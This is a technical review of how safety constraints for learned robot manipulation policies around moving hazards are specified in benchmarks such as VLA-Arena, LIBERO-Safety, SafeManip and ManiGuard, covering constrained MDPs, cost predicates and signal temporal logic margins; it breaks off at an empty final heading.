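# Safety constraints for robot manipulation policies around moving hazards: how they are specified and whether learned policies respect them

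## Learned manipulation policies and why moving hazards are hard for them

A robot manipulation policy is a program that turns what a robot senses into movements of its arm and gripper. Engineers used to write these programs by hand, one task at a time. Many laboratories now train a single neural network on recorded demonstrations and give it the task in words, such as "put the bowl on the plate". This kind of network is called a vision-language-action (VLA) policy. The best VLA policies finish nearly all the standard simulated tasks. Finishing without hitting anything is a separate requirement, and it is harder to meet when the obstacle is moving, like a mug that someone slides across the table or the hand that slides it. A moving hazard here is any object or body part that moves independently of the robot and that the robot must not touch, disturb or come too near.

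### From camera images to motor commands

*One View, One Action* (2026) gives a compact formula for what such a policy computes at time $t$:

$$[a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}] = \pi_\theta(O_t, l, s_t), \qquad a_t = [\Delta p_t, \Delta r_t, g_t]$$

The policy takes as input the current camera images $O_t$, the written instruction $l$ and the robot's own state $s_t$, which consists of the gripper's position, orientation and opening. It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of $H$ commands that each specify a small displacement, a small rotation and a gripper setting. The inputs don't include a list of other objects, so the policy has to get any information about a nearby glass or hand from the images.

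These commands specify positions, and a lower control layer determines the force. Zhang and Deng (2026) explain in *Neuro Inspired Robotics* that most policies send targets 5 to 50 times a second, and that a fixed servo controller, running at up to 1,000 cycles a second, converts the gap between target and actual position into motor torque. That controller cannot distinguish an obstacle from a contact the task requires. If the arm runs into something, the torque grows with the position error until the object yields or a limit trips.

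Training is mostly imitation. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its commands match the person's. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, use the plain version, behavioural cloning, which for one task minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t}),\, a_t\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $o_{\le t}$ the observations so far, $a_t$ the command the person gave and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of mismatch. Safety has no term of its own here. If no demonstrator ever had to dodge anything, the data contain no dodging to copy. Motion makes this shortage worse, because people cannot steer an arm by remote control around objects that move faster than they can track. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicVLA*, had to build an automatic demonstrator to record such episodes at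 all.

### What a success rate leaves out

LIBERO, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, is among the most widely used tests for these policies. It contains 130 simulated household tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Each task's goal consists of one or more predicates, which are true-or-false tests on the state of the scene such as On(bowl, plate) or Open(drawer). There is no graded reward, and the simulation stops once every predicate is true. A task file lists the objects, their layout and the goal. Later benchmarks add safety conditions to the file's language, BDDL. *GIFT* (2026) describes current practice as running four suites of ten tasks, with 50 attempts per task. The success rate is the share of those 2,000 episodes that reach the goal before time runs out.

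A policy's success score does not depend on how it reaches the goal. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept the LIBERO tasks unchanged, with no people in the scenes, and added checks during each episode, for example that no contact exceeds 200 newtons and that no bystander object shifts by more than 5 mm. Fifteen of the eighteen policies tested succeeded in more than 90% of episodes on average, but those fifteen broke at least one check in 18 to 28% of episodes.

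A safety constraint makes such a check part of the problem. It is a stated condition on the robot and its surroundings that must hold throughout an episode, or at its end. The formal parent of most work on the subject is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward to maximise. The constrained kind adds a cost $c$ and a limit $d$. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026), which still credits Altman, states the problem as

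$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

This means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most $d$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below one, makes later steps count for less. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives the general form with several costs, so contact with a person and contact with a cup can have separate limits.

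If collisions are penalized by subtracting from the reward, the designer has to guess the size of the penalty, according to Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The robot learns to collide if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large, and the designer can't calculate the right size from the safety requirement before training. They add that a rule against striking people stays the same whatever the robot is building, so a separate cost function should transfer between tasks better than a blended reward.

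Because the formula limits only the expected cost, a policy can satisfy it despite rare but prolonged contact. Suppose each time step of contact has a cost of 1, the limit is 1 and there is no discounting. A policy that runs 99 clean episodes and then presses against someone's hand for 100 steps in the hundredth has an average cost of exactly 1, so it satisfies the constraint. A limit of zero rules this out, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if they practically never occur, but it also disqualifies a policy that makes contact once in a thousand episodes. Ray and colleagues mention intermediate forms, such as a cap on the probability that the total cost exceeds some amount.

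Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that Ray and colleagues released in 2019, was an early use of this framework with moving hazards. It includes "gremlins", fast-moving objects that the robot must not touch, and each time step of contact adds a cost of 1. The robots were a point, a small car and a four-legged walker. They moved across a floor, had no arms and received no written instructions.

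### Four ways an episode can end

When episodes have both a goal and a constraint, a success rate alone doesn't describe the results. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *SafeManip* (2026) both sort every episode by whether the policy reached the goal and whether it violated a constraint. For example, a robot might have to put a spoon in a bowl while a person slides a mug across the table, with the constraint that its arm touches neither the mug nor the person.

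| | No violation | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal reached** | Safe success: the arm lets the mug pass, then places the spoon | Unsafe success: the spoon lands in the bowl, but the forearm clips the mug |
| **Goal not reached** | Safe failure: the arm holds back until time runs out | Unsafe failure: the arm hits the mug and drops the spoon |

LIBERO's success rate counts safe and unsafe successes together, so it doesn't show how many were unsafe. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, placed a hazard object in LIBERO scenes and ran π0.5, a VLA policy from Physical Intelligence, under six conditions: five patterns of hazard motion and one with a stationary hazard. On average, the policy reached the goal in 62.93% of episodes and disturbed the hazard in 65.62%. It reached the goal without disturbing the hazard in 29.35%. The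 remaining figures follow by subtraction: 33.58% of episodes were unsafe successes, 32.04% were unsafe failures and 5.03% were safe failures. More than half of the successes were therefore unsafe. The test for a disturbance is strict, since a shift of little more than 1 mm from the hazard's scripted position counts, but 53.85% of all episodes also had a recorded contact between the robot and the hazard.

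### What motion adds

Around a fixed hazard, a robot that never moves is perfectly safe and perfectly useless. Around a moving one it may not even be safe. Say the constraint is that the hand stays at least a distance $r$ from the hazard:

$$\lVert x(t) - o(t) \rVert \ge r$$

with $x(t)$ the position of the robot's hand and $o(t)$ that of the hazard. If $o$ is constant, the set of permitted positions is the same from start to finish, and a path that is clear once stays clear. If $o$ changes, the permitted set moves with it. A path that was clear when the policy computed it can run through the hazard half a second later, and an arm that has stopped can break the constraint because the hazard arrives.

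Moving hazards do not always lead to more collisions than stationary ones. In Agarwal's results, π0.5 without protection disturbed a stationary hazard in 83.49% of episodes but one that moved 300 mm away in only 45.99%, probably because the moving hazard left the arm's path. Collision rates from static and moving scenes are therefore hard to compare without knowing where the hazard was heading. When motion does make a hazard harder to avoid, it is because the policy's information about the scene may not include speed and is always somewhat out of date.

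The first difficulty is judging speed, because a hand at rest and a hand sweeping past can look almost identical in a single image. According to Zhang and Deng, most VLA policies act on one frame, because every extra frame multiplies the data the network has to process. *HAMLET* (2025) reports that simply adding four past frames slowed each computation by about 35% and raised peak memory about 3.6 times. Some recent designs that focus on motion still use a single frame. *MotionWeave* (2026), for example, learns from future frames during training, but its policy receives only the current image at run time.

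Some policies do use past observations. LIBERO's 2023 baselines already took the history of observations as input. *ContextVLA* (2025) conditions its action chunks on several frames, *MotionVLA* (2026) turns past head-camera images into a compact memory that the policy can query, and DynamicVLA takes a short window of frames. Whether history makes a policy safer is mostly untested. In *SafeManip*'s trials on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the only policy with a memory had the largest share of safe successes. This is encouraging, but that policy differs from the others in too many ways to attribute the result to memory.

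The second problem is that the policy issues all the commands in a chunk without taking a new observation. Policies use chunks partly because one pass through a VLA network is slow. Zhang and Deng report 50 to 300 milliseconds, too long to supply a new command at every control step. Making fewer decisions per episode also gives small errors fewer chances to compound. In Agarwal's set-up, the policy returns ten commands, which the robot executes at 20 per second, so a chunk lasts 0.5 s. The hazards in that benchmark move at 50 mm/s and cover only 25 mm in that time. A human hand moving at 1.6 m/s would cover 0.8 m, about the reach of a tabletop arm.

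That is the favourable case, because it ignores the time the network needs to produce the first command. With its released settings, π0.5 took 343 ms per call on the laptop graphics processor that Agarwal used. If the robot waits for each call to finish, the last command of a chunk ends 0.843 s after the camera took the image used to compute it. Zhang and Deng put the upper end of chunk lengths at 2 s.

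| Time since the last image | Hazard at 50 mm/s moves | Hand at 1.6 m/s moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s (ten commands at 20 per second) | 25 mm | 0.8 m |
| 0.843 s (the same, plus 343 ms of computing) | 42 mm | 1.35 m |
| 2 s (a long chunk, computing time ignored) | 100 mm | 3.2 m |

Executing only the first few commands of each chunk helps, but the computing time remains, and the hand travels 0.55 m in those 343 milliseconds. A separate program can correct commands in the middle of a chunk, for instance with a control barrier function, which limits how fast the arm may approach a hazard. This program needs its own up-to-date estimate of where the hazard is.

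Xie and colleagues isolated the effect of this delay, which they call a perception–execution mismatch. The object keeps moving while the network computes, so the commands fit a scene that no longer exists. Their policy, DynamicVLA, is small by current standards at 0.4 billion parameters. It needs 0.226 s to compute each chunk, or about six steps at 25 commands per second, so roughly the first six commands are out of date when the chunk is ready. Ordinary execution runs them late, but DynamicVLA discards them and starts with the first command whose time has not yet passed. It also starts computing the next chunk as soon as the last computation ends, so the arm never has to wait.

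The policies had to grasp and place simulated objects moving at up to 1 m/s. DynamicVLA succeeded in 47.06% of 1,800 trials, compared with 13.61% for the best of nine other policies, which Xie and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same data. With both timing measures switched off, DynamicVLA's success rate fell to 30.27%, so the timing measures account for about half of its lead. The rest presumably comes from the smaller, faster model and its training. Replacing the image encoder with a slower one raised the computing time to 0.523 s and cut success to 28.89%, although the swap also changed what the network extracts from the images. Even in the full system, the image used to compute the current command is about 0.45 s old by the time the next chunk takes over.

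In all these trials, the moving object was the target. Xie and colleagues did not test whether a policy can avoid a moving object, and a policy that can grasp one may not be able to avoid one. Avoidance is easier in one respect, because keeping a large distance can make up for poor timing, whereas a grasp needs the right place at the right moment. But being late is usually more serious in avoidance than in grasping, where it usually means one failed attempt. A robot that moves away too late can make contact with a person, and its servo controller then keeps pushing towards a target that the policy chose before the person's hand was there.

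## Writing the hazard into the task file: scripted motion and forbidden events

Testing whether a policy keeps clear of a moving hazard, such as a mug, requires specifying how the hazard moves and which events count as violations. VLA-Arena and LIBERO-Safety, two recent benchmarks for VLA policies, specify both in the task file, next to the goal. The hazard is an ordinary simulated object with a scripted path, and the safety constraint is a list of forbidden events that the simulator can detect.

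A hazard scripted in the task file follows the same timetable in every run, so two policies face the same test and another laboratory can repeat it. The physics engine already tracks positions and contacts, so a program can decide whether a violation occurred without people having to judge near misses from video. The designer can make the hazard faster or forbid another event by editing a line of text. Testing with a person waving a hand in front of a real arm has none of these advantages and could injure the person.

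### From goals to forbidden events

Both benchmarks extend BDDL (Behavior Domain Definition Language), the language of LIBERO's task files, which comes from an earlier benchmark of household activities called BEHAVIOR. A BDDL file gives the objects, the starting facts and the goal. It deliberately omits the route between start and goal so that one file can accept many different solutions. Plain BDDL therefore cannot forbid events along the way. If a robot knocks over a glass and stands it up again, the final state is the same as if it had never touched the glass.

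Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-Arena*, added a block for moving objects and a block for costs, and named the result CBDDL, with the C for "constrained". Of the benchmark's 170 tasks, 75 concern safety, and 15 of those form a suite called DynamicObstacles. In one of them, the robot has to push a tomato into the space between two teapots. A shortened file for such a task could look like this, with a simplified start and goal and with motion and cost lines adapted from the published examples:

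```
(:objects  tomato_1 teapot_1 teapot_2 toy_motorbike_1)
(:init     (On tomato_1 table_left))
(:goal     (On tomato_1 between_teapots))
(:moving_objects
  (toy_motorbike_1
    (:motion_type linear)
    (:motion_direction (0 1 0))
    (:motion_travel_dist 0.7)
    (:motion_period 125)))
(:cost (And
    (CheckGripperContact toy_motorbike_1)
    (InContact tomato_1 toy_motorbike_1)
    (Fall teapot_1)))
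```

The designer can choose among four types of motion:

| Motion type | What the designer specifies | Resulting path |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Direction, one-way distance, steps per full cycle | Back and forth along a straight line |
| Circular | Centre, steps per revolution | A circle through the starting point at constant speed |
| Waypoint | A list of positions and orientations | Straight legs from each point to the next, turning smoothly |
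| Projectile | Initial speed, direction, gravity | The arc of a thrown or falling object |

For circular motion, the radius is the distance between the object's starting point and the centre, so a designer who changes that distance also changes the object's speed, even without editing the motion block. At 125 steps per revolution, an object that starts 0.2 m from the centre moves about 10 mm per step, and one that starts 0.4 m away moves about 20 mm. An object thrown horizontally from half a metre above the table lands after 0.32 s, which is less than the half-second chunk in Agarwal's set-up. If the throw begins just after the policy has taken an image, the object lands before the policy takes its next one.

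The simulator places each moving object at its next scripted position at every step. The object can bump into the robot, but the robot can't push it off course. This is useful for benchmarking because a policy can't change the test by pushing the obstacle aside.

### How fast is the toy motorbike?

The motorbike in the file above is Zhang and colleagues' own example of a moving hazard. It travels 0.7 m along the table and returns, and the whole cycle takes 125 steps. If its speed is constant, its position at step $t$ is

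$$o(t) = o_0 + d\left(1 - \left|\,1 - \frac{2\,(t \bmod T)}{T}\right|\right)\hat v$$

where $o_0$ is the starting point, $d = 0.7$ m the one-way distance, $T = 125$ the number of steps per cycle and $\hat v$ the direction, scaled to length one. The expression in brackets rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the cycle and falls back to 0 in the second. The motorbike covers 1.4 m in 125 steps, or 11.2 mm per step.

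Converting this into a speed requires the length of a step, which the motion block doesn't include. If a step is one robot command, at 20 commands per second as in Agarwal's set-up, the motorbike moves at 0.224 m/s and completes a cycle in 6.25 s. If a step were instead one update of the physics engine, at MuJoCo's default of 2 ms, the toy would move at 5.6 m/s and complete four cycles a second. The first reading must be the intended one, but reusing the file with a different control rate changes the hazard's speed. At 50 commands per second, for example, the motorbike moves at 0.56 m/s.

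The motorbike moves at 0.224 m/s, over four times as fast as Agarwal's hazards and about a seventh as fast as a hand moving at 1.6 m/s. It travels 112 mm during a ten-command chunk, or 189 mm including π0.5's computing time.

In the simulation, the motorbike probably doesn't move during that computing time. Its clock counts simulation steps, and none pass while the network computes unless the evaluation program adds idle steps to compensate. Without those idle steps, the perception–execution mismatch that Xie and colleagues measured would largely disappear from the test, and a slow policy would look safer than it is. Counting steps makes the script repeatable on any computer, but it also removes much of the difficulty of dealing with moving hazards.

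### What a violation costs

The cost block uses two kinds of predicate. The simulator checks the first kind at every step and adds 1 to the cost for each one that is true. It checks the second kind once, when the episode ends, and adds 10 for each one that is true.

| When the check happens | Predicate | Condition that triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | InContact | Two named objects touch |
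| Every step | CheckGripperContact | The gripper's fingers touch a named object |
| Every step | CheckDistance | Two objects are closer than a set distance, e.g. 0.05 m for a knife and a hand |
| Every step | CheckGripperDist | The gripper is closer to an object than a set distance |
| Every step | CheckForce | The contact force exceeds a limit, e.g. 8 newtons on an apple |
| End of episode | Fall | The object's height or tilt implies that it fell |
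| End of episode | Collide | The object collided with anything during the episode |
| End of episode | NotOn | The object is not on its support |

Three of the per-step predicates also have versions for parts of an object, so a task can allow the robot to hold scissors by the handles but not by the blades.

The cumulative cost of an episode $\tau$ with $L$ steps is then

$$CC(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\sum_{k} c_k(s_t, a_t) \;+\; 10\sum_{j} e_j(\tau)$$

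$c_k$ is 1 if the $k$-th per-step predicate is true at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $e_j$ is the result of the $j$-th check at the end. Zhang and colleagues' main definition contains only the first sum, and their appendix adds the second, which has a weight of 10.

If the gripper touches the motorbike for ten steps, the cost is 10. If a teapot falls over and the robot does nothing else wrong, the cost is also 10. Assuming 20 steps per second, the benchmark therefore treats a fallen teapot and half a second of contact as equally bad. At 50 steps per second, the same contact would have a cost of 25, while the cost for the teapot would still be 10. The only reason Zhang and colleagues give for the teapot's weight is that the end-of-episode signal should be distinct enough, so the weight isn't an estimate of relative harm.

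On the tasks with half-filled containers, the leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues publish with their software shows that each of the six policies has an average cost of exactly ten times its success rate. This would happen if every successful episode incurred one end-of-episode penalty and no failed episode incurred any. That would be strange for a test of spilling, and it may mean that the predicate is triggered by something about reaching the goal.

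The meaning of And in the cost block above is also uncertain. The sensible reading is that it joins the items of a list, since the comments in the published example describe each line as its own prohibition and the cost formula adds up the constraints one by one. A logical And can't be intended, because the block would then be true only if all its events happened at once, and a robot could hit the motorbike freely as long as the teapot stayed upright. But if And joins a list, overlapping items count twice. If the tomato is in the gripper and both touch the motorbike for ten steps, the cost is 20.

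A list also covers only what its writer thought of. CheckGripperContact detects contact only with the fingers, so if the forearm hits the motorbike, none of the lines above applies and the cost is zero. Adding Collide for the motorbike would give that collision a flat cost of 10, but it would do the same if the motorbike ran into anything else. Fan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by applying the same generic checks to every scene, such as the 5 mm limit on the movement of bystander objects. A task-specific list is more precise about what matters in a scene, but it is easier to get wrong.

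### Freezing the hazard

When a per-step predicate that involves a moving object becomes true, the simulator removes the object's motion script, so the object stops where it is. Zhang and colleagues describe this as optional in one passage and automatic in another. It is meant to leave every failed episode in a comparable state for later analysis.

Once contact freezes the motorbike, the cost depends mainly on how quickly the policy retreats from a stationary obstacle. Suppose the gripper touches the motorbike at step 100 of a 300-step episode. If the arm withdraws after ten steps and stays clear, the episode's cost is 10, because the motorbike never moves again. If the arm stalls against it, the cost is 200. Without the freeze, an arm parked halfway along the route would meet the motorbike every 62 or 63 steps, four or five times in the episode, and the cost would reflect how often the arm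 got in the way. Quick retreat is worth measuring, but it is a different skill from avoiding the obstacle in the first place.

The rule interacts badly with distance limits, because adding one makes the task file stricter but can reduce the number of contacts recorded from the same policy. If the designer forbids both contact with the motorbike and the gripper coming within 5 cm of it, a motorbike approaching a stationary gripper at 11.2 mm per step stops at the first step inside the limit, still about 4 to 5 cm away. Without the limit, it would have hit the gripper four or five steps later. With the limit, they touch only if the arm moves into the motorbike.

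Success rates change too, because VLA-Arena reports the goal and the cost separately and a violation doesn't end the episode. After the first touch, the obstacle is stationary, so the rest of the task is easier unless the obstacle blocks the route. This also matches the policies' training, since in the main experiments Zhang and colleagues trained them only on the easiest level, L0, where the obstacles in DynamicObstacles don't move.

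### Human hands in LIBERO-Safety

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that earlier benchmarks, including VLA-Arena, mostly test whether robots avoid simple inanimate objects on a tabletop. Its Unified Behavior Domain Definition Language (UBDDL) describes a task by four components: the goal, the safety constraints, the starting conditions, and settings for the cameras, appearance and sensor noise.

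Its dynamics block supports only linear and circular motion, fewer types than CBDDL. Linear motion works as it does for the motorbike, plus a height offset that lets the object travel above the table. Circular motion also takes an initial orientation and an integration step length, so the file records at least one of the time settings that CBDDL leaves to the simulator.

Cui and colleagues use MANO, a mathematical model of the shape and joints of the human hand, and GrabNet, a neural network that generates plausible grasps, to produce 462 combinations of a hand and an object it holds. In a suite called Free-Space Hand-Object Avoidance, the robot must complete its task without hitting them. The hand is still at the first level and moves at the second, and the third introduces objects and postures absent from the training data. Hand and object move as one rigid unit. In the published sample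 file, the hand holds a bottle of black pepper and has a travel distance of zero, so it doesn't move.

UBDDL has two kinds of constraint, contact and force. One form of contact constraint forbids the robot from touching a given object. It applies to the whole arm, so it would detect contact by the forearm, which the motorbike example misses. Another form forbids contact between two objects, such as the bowl the robot is carrying and a perfume bottle. The force constraint permits contact up to a limit $F_{\max}$. At each contact, the simulator calculates how hard each side of the gripper presses at right angles to the surface and compares the larger value with the limit. This suits tasks where the robot must work close to a person's hand and a light touch may be acceptable but a squeeze is not. The check excludes forces along the surface, so it would not register a sideways drag across the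 skin.

Where CBDDL freezes the hazard, LIBERO-Safety stops the whole episode. Any violation ends it at once as a failure, so success always means reaching the goal without a violation. The two benchmarks would record the same accidents very differently:

| What happens, at 20 steps per second | VLA-Arena | LIBERO-Safety |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper touches the hazard for 0.5 s, then the robot finishes the task | Success, cost 10 | Failure at the first step of contact |
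| The gripper touches the hazard at step 100 of 300 and stays there | Failure, cost 200 | The same failure |
| The forearm touches the hazard for 0.5 s, then the robot finishes the task | Success, cost 0 with the list above | Failure at the first step of contact |

Ending the episode at the first contact shows more clearly whether the robot ever broke a rule, and it avoids the distortions of the freeze. But it records nothing after that contact, so a robot that brushes a hand and pulls back gets the same result as one that would have kept pushing. It also makes unsafe successes impossible to count, because the episode ends before a robot that has collided can reach its goal.

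### What a script leaves out

The two benchmarks support the claim that scripted hazards are easy to vary. Cui and colleagues generated 7,603 different scenes from UBDDL files, and Zhang and colleagues provide commands for packaging and sharing new tasks. Users don't necessarily take advantage of this flexibility. *LoopVLA* (2026) evaluates on only the L0 tasks of VLA-Arena and averages success over all the suites, so its score includes the DynamicObstacles suite without any moving obstacles.

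Scripted motion can still be unpredictable to the policy. The numbers in a CBDDL motion block are fixed, but the policy isn't given them, so it can't predict a sharp turn in a waypoint path it has never encountered. UBDDL can also draw a moving object's trajectory from a probability distribution when it sets up the scene. In principle this covers any random motion that is independent of the robot, since each possible course of events can be written as its own script and the designer can sample as many as needed. In practice, a distribution over straight lines and circles produces nothing much like a person who hesitates, changes their mind and reaches for a different cup.

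Hazards that react to the robot are another matter. In both languages, the hazard's position depends on the script and the time:

$$o(t) = f(t)$$

A person's next position also depends on where the arm is:

$$o(t+1) = g\big(o(t),\, x(t)\big)$$

with $x(t)$ the position of the robot's hand, as before. Sampling more scripts doesn't fix this, because which script is realistic depends on what the arm does during the episode. The only reaction in either language is CBDDL's freeze, and it comes after the violation. The error can go in either direction. Many people would pull their hand away from an approaching arm, so a scripted hand that sails straight into it exaggerates the danger. But people also reach for the same object as the robot, or assume that it will stop for them, and then a scripted hand makes the task too easy. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation cannot fully capture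 unpredictable human behaviour.

A simpler defect is that the distance limits don't depend on the hazard's speed. Zhang and colleagues use 5 cm in their example of a knife and a hand. A hazard moving at 50 mm/s takes a second to cover that distance, and the toy motorbike takes 0.22 s. A hand at 1.6 m/s takes 0.03 s, about a tenth of the time π0.5 takes to compute its next chunk. At 20 checks per second, the hand moves 80 mm between checks, so it can cut across the edge of the forbidden zone without any check catching it inside.

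The designer knows the script, so they could calculate a suitable limit for each hazard by hand. For the motorbike and a delay of 0.843 s, the limit would be 0.19 m if the arm stood still. If the arm is moving towards the motorbike at 0.25 m/s, the gap closes at 0.474 m/s and the limit has to be 0.40 m. The policy chooses the arm's speed during the episode, so the speed isn't in the task file, and CheckDistance accepts only a fixed number.

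## Writing the constraint as a margin in distance, speed and time

An alternative to listing forbidden events is to measure how dangerous a motion was. This approach describes the motion by distance, speed and time and computes a robustness margin, a number that is positive if the episode kept the rule and negative if it broke it. The further the margin is from zero, the further the episode was from the limit. Margins matter as much for forces as for distances. Fan and colleagues point out that under a 200-newton limit, a yes-or-no check treats a contact of 201 newtons the same as one of 500.

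### Signal temporal logic

The usual language for such rules is signal temporal logic (STL). According to *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016), it began as an extension of an older logic of timed events to quantities with real-number values, such as a distance or a speed. Its building blocks are comparisons such as $d(t) \ge 0.10$, where $d(t) = \lVert x(t) - o(t) \rVert$ is the distance in metres between the gripper and a person's hand. Three operators apply such conditions over a window from $a$ to $b$ seconds from now:

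| Operator | When it is true | Its margin |
|---|---|---|
| Always, $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at every moment in the window | The smallest margin of $\varphi$ in the window |
| Eventually, $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at some moment in the window | The largest margin of $\varphi$ in the window |
| Until, $\varphi_1\,U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ | $\varphi_2$ becomes true in the window, and $\varphi_1$ holds up to then | For each possible changeover, the smaller of $\varphi_2$'s margin then and $\varphi_1$'s worst margin before; then the largest of these |

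The margins follow from a few rules, which *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists. The margin of $d \ge 0.10$ is $d - 0.10$. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" takes the larger. "Always" is an "and" over every moment in the window, so its margin is the worst value over time. For the rule that gripper and hand stay at least 0.10 m apart during an episode of length $T$, this gives

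$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le T}\,\big(d(t) - 0.10\big)$$

Suppose a person reaches past a working arm, and a camera measures the following (all numbers are invented for illustration):

| Time (s) | Distance to hand (m) | Distance minus 0.10 (m) | Arm speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
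| 1.00 | 0.13 | **0.03** | 0.20 |
| 1.25 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 1.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The episode satisfies the rule by 3 cm. If the hand had come as close as 0.06 m, the margin would have been −0.04 m. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes the margin as roughly how much the signal could change before the rule switches between satisfied and violated. In this case, a camera that overestimates distances by 4 cm could hide a violation.

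The margin depends only on the worst moment, so an arm that spends an instant at 0.13 m from the hand gets the same result as one that stays there for a minute. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) proposes a score based on averages. Cumulative cost counts how long a violation lasted but not how severe it was. For a person's hand, the worst moment is probably the better summary, because a single blow can cause injury.

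### Adding a deadline

A distance rule can't express that the arm should react to the hand. For that, STL combines the operators. The following rule requires the arm to slow to 0.25 m/s or less within half a second whenever the hand comes within 0.3 m:

$$G\big(d < 0.3 \;\rightarrow\; F_{[0,\,0.5]}\,(v \le 0.25)\big)$$

"If p then q" means "not p, or q", so the margin at each moment is the larger of $d - 0.3$ and the largest value of $0.25 - v$ over the next half second. In the table, the hand is first inside the 0.3 m zone at 0.5 s. The arm slows to 0.20 m/s by 1.0 s, the end of the half-second window, which gives a margin of 0.05 m/s. No other row has a smaller margin, so the margin for the whole episode is 0.05.

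If the arm starts to brake one row later, it is still moving at 0.40 m/s when the deadline passes, and the margin becomes −0.02. This value is the distance term, because the rule would not have applied at 0.5 s if the hand had been 2 cm further away. The margin does not measure how late the arm was (a quarter of a second) or how much too fast it was moving at the deadline (0.15 m/s). The formula also compares metres with metres per second as if they were the same unit. Fan and colleagues avoid mixing units by dividing each violation by a scale for its type of constraint.

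The rule has a loophole too. One slow moment in every half second satisfies it, so the arm could speed up in between while the hand is still there. "Until" closes the loophole, by requiring the arm to stay slow until the hand is at least 0.3 m away again. But ordinary "until" also requires the hand to leave eventually, and the robot can't make a person move their hand. The rule needs a weak until, written $W$, which is also true if the first condition simply holds to the end:

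$$G\big(d < 0.3 \;\rightarrow\; F_{[0,\,0.5]}\,(v \le 0.25\ \,W\ \,d \ge 0.3)\big)$$

Programs can compute these margins while the robot is moving. *RTAMT* (2020), one such tool, treats signals as constant between samples, so it can miss the closest approach if the samples are far apart. If a rule has a deadline, such as half a second for the arm to respond to the hand, the program can confirm a violation only after the deadline has passed.

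### From a formula to an automaton

SafeManip and a similar benchmark, ManiGuard, express timing but not the margin. They use linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), which builds formulas from true-or-false predicates. The numbers are inside the predicates, so a formula about "hand near" and "arm slow" has the same truth value whether the hand is 0.29 m or 0.01 m away. "Finite traces" means that the episode has a last step, so "eventually" means by that step. LTLf also has a "next" operator, which refers to the following step.

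Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, wrote LTLf rules for 200 simulated household tasks. In some of them, the robot has to put a lid on a container before carrying it:

$$\text{on}(container, table)\ \,W\ \,\text{on}(lid, container)$$

With an ordinary "until", a robot that never moved would break this rule, because the lid would never go on. Peng and colleagues use only "always" and weak "until", so every violation happens at a definite step and nothing later can undo it.

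Before the episode starts, a program translates each formula into an automaton, a short list of states with instructions for moving between them. At every step, the automaton checks which predicates are true and moves to its next state. *SafeManip* has a rule that a grasp must stay stable until release, and the automaton for this rule has three states. It begins in a waiting state and moves to a holding state when the gripper grasps an object. A clean release returns it to waiting. If the object slips first, the automaton enters a violation state that it can't leave. The current state contains everything the monitor needs from the past, so the monitor doesn't have to search the recording at each step.

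An automaton that stays in the violation state can give a single verdict per episode, which is what ManiGuard reports, but it can't register a second violation. SafeManip therefore pairs each rule with a recovery condition and resets the automaton when that condition is met, so it can record repeated violations and how long each one lasted. A violation ends the episode in LIBERO-Safety, but not in ManiGuard or SafeManip.

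SafeManip also gives its "eventually" rules a deadline of 100 steps, or 5 s at 20 steps per second. For example, a robot that hits an obstacle while closing a door has to start retracting within 5 s. The rule about slowing down for a hand would have the same form, with a deadline of 10 steps. Without a deadline, an "eventually" rule could fail only at the last step of an episode.

Both benchmarks would need changes before they could judge an encounter with a moving hand. SafeManip counts forbidden contact only once it has lasted more than 20 consecutive steps, about a second, and it sets no force threshold, so it would count a light touch that lasts two seconds but not a hard blow that lasts one step. A person checked all 81 violations that the monitor found in human demonstrations, plus 19 cases that it had passed, and agreed every time. Agreement fell to 75% when the tolerance was 40 steps.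 This is good evidence that 40 steps is too long, but weak evidence that 20 is short enough, because the check included so few cases that the monitor had passed.

ManiGuard ignores violations that occur before the robot first touches an object relevant to the task, to avoid blaming the policy for a scene that was unsafe from the start. This made no difference in Peng and colleagues' experiments, where every first violation came later. But with a moving hand in the scene, the robot could hit the hand on its way to the first object and still be judged "safe".

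### Speed and separation monitoring

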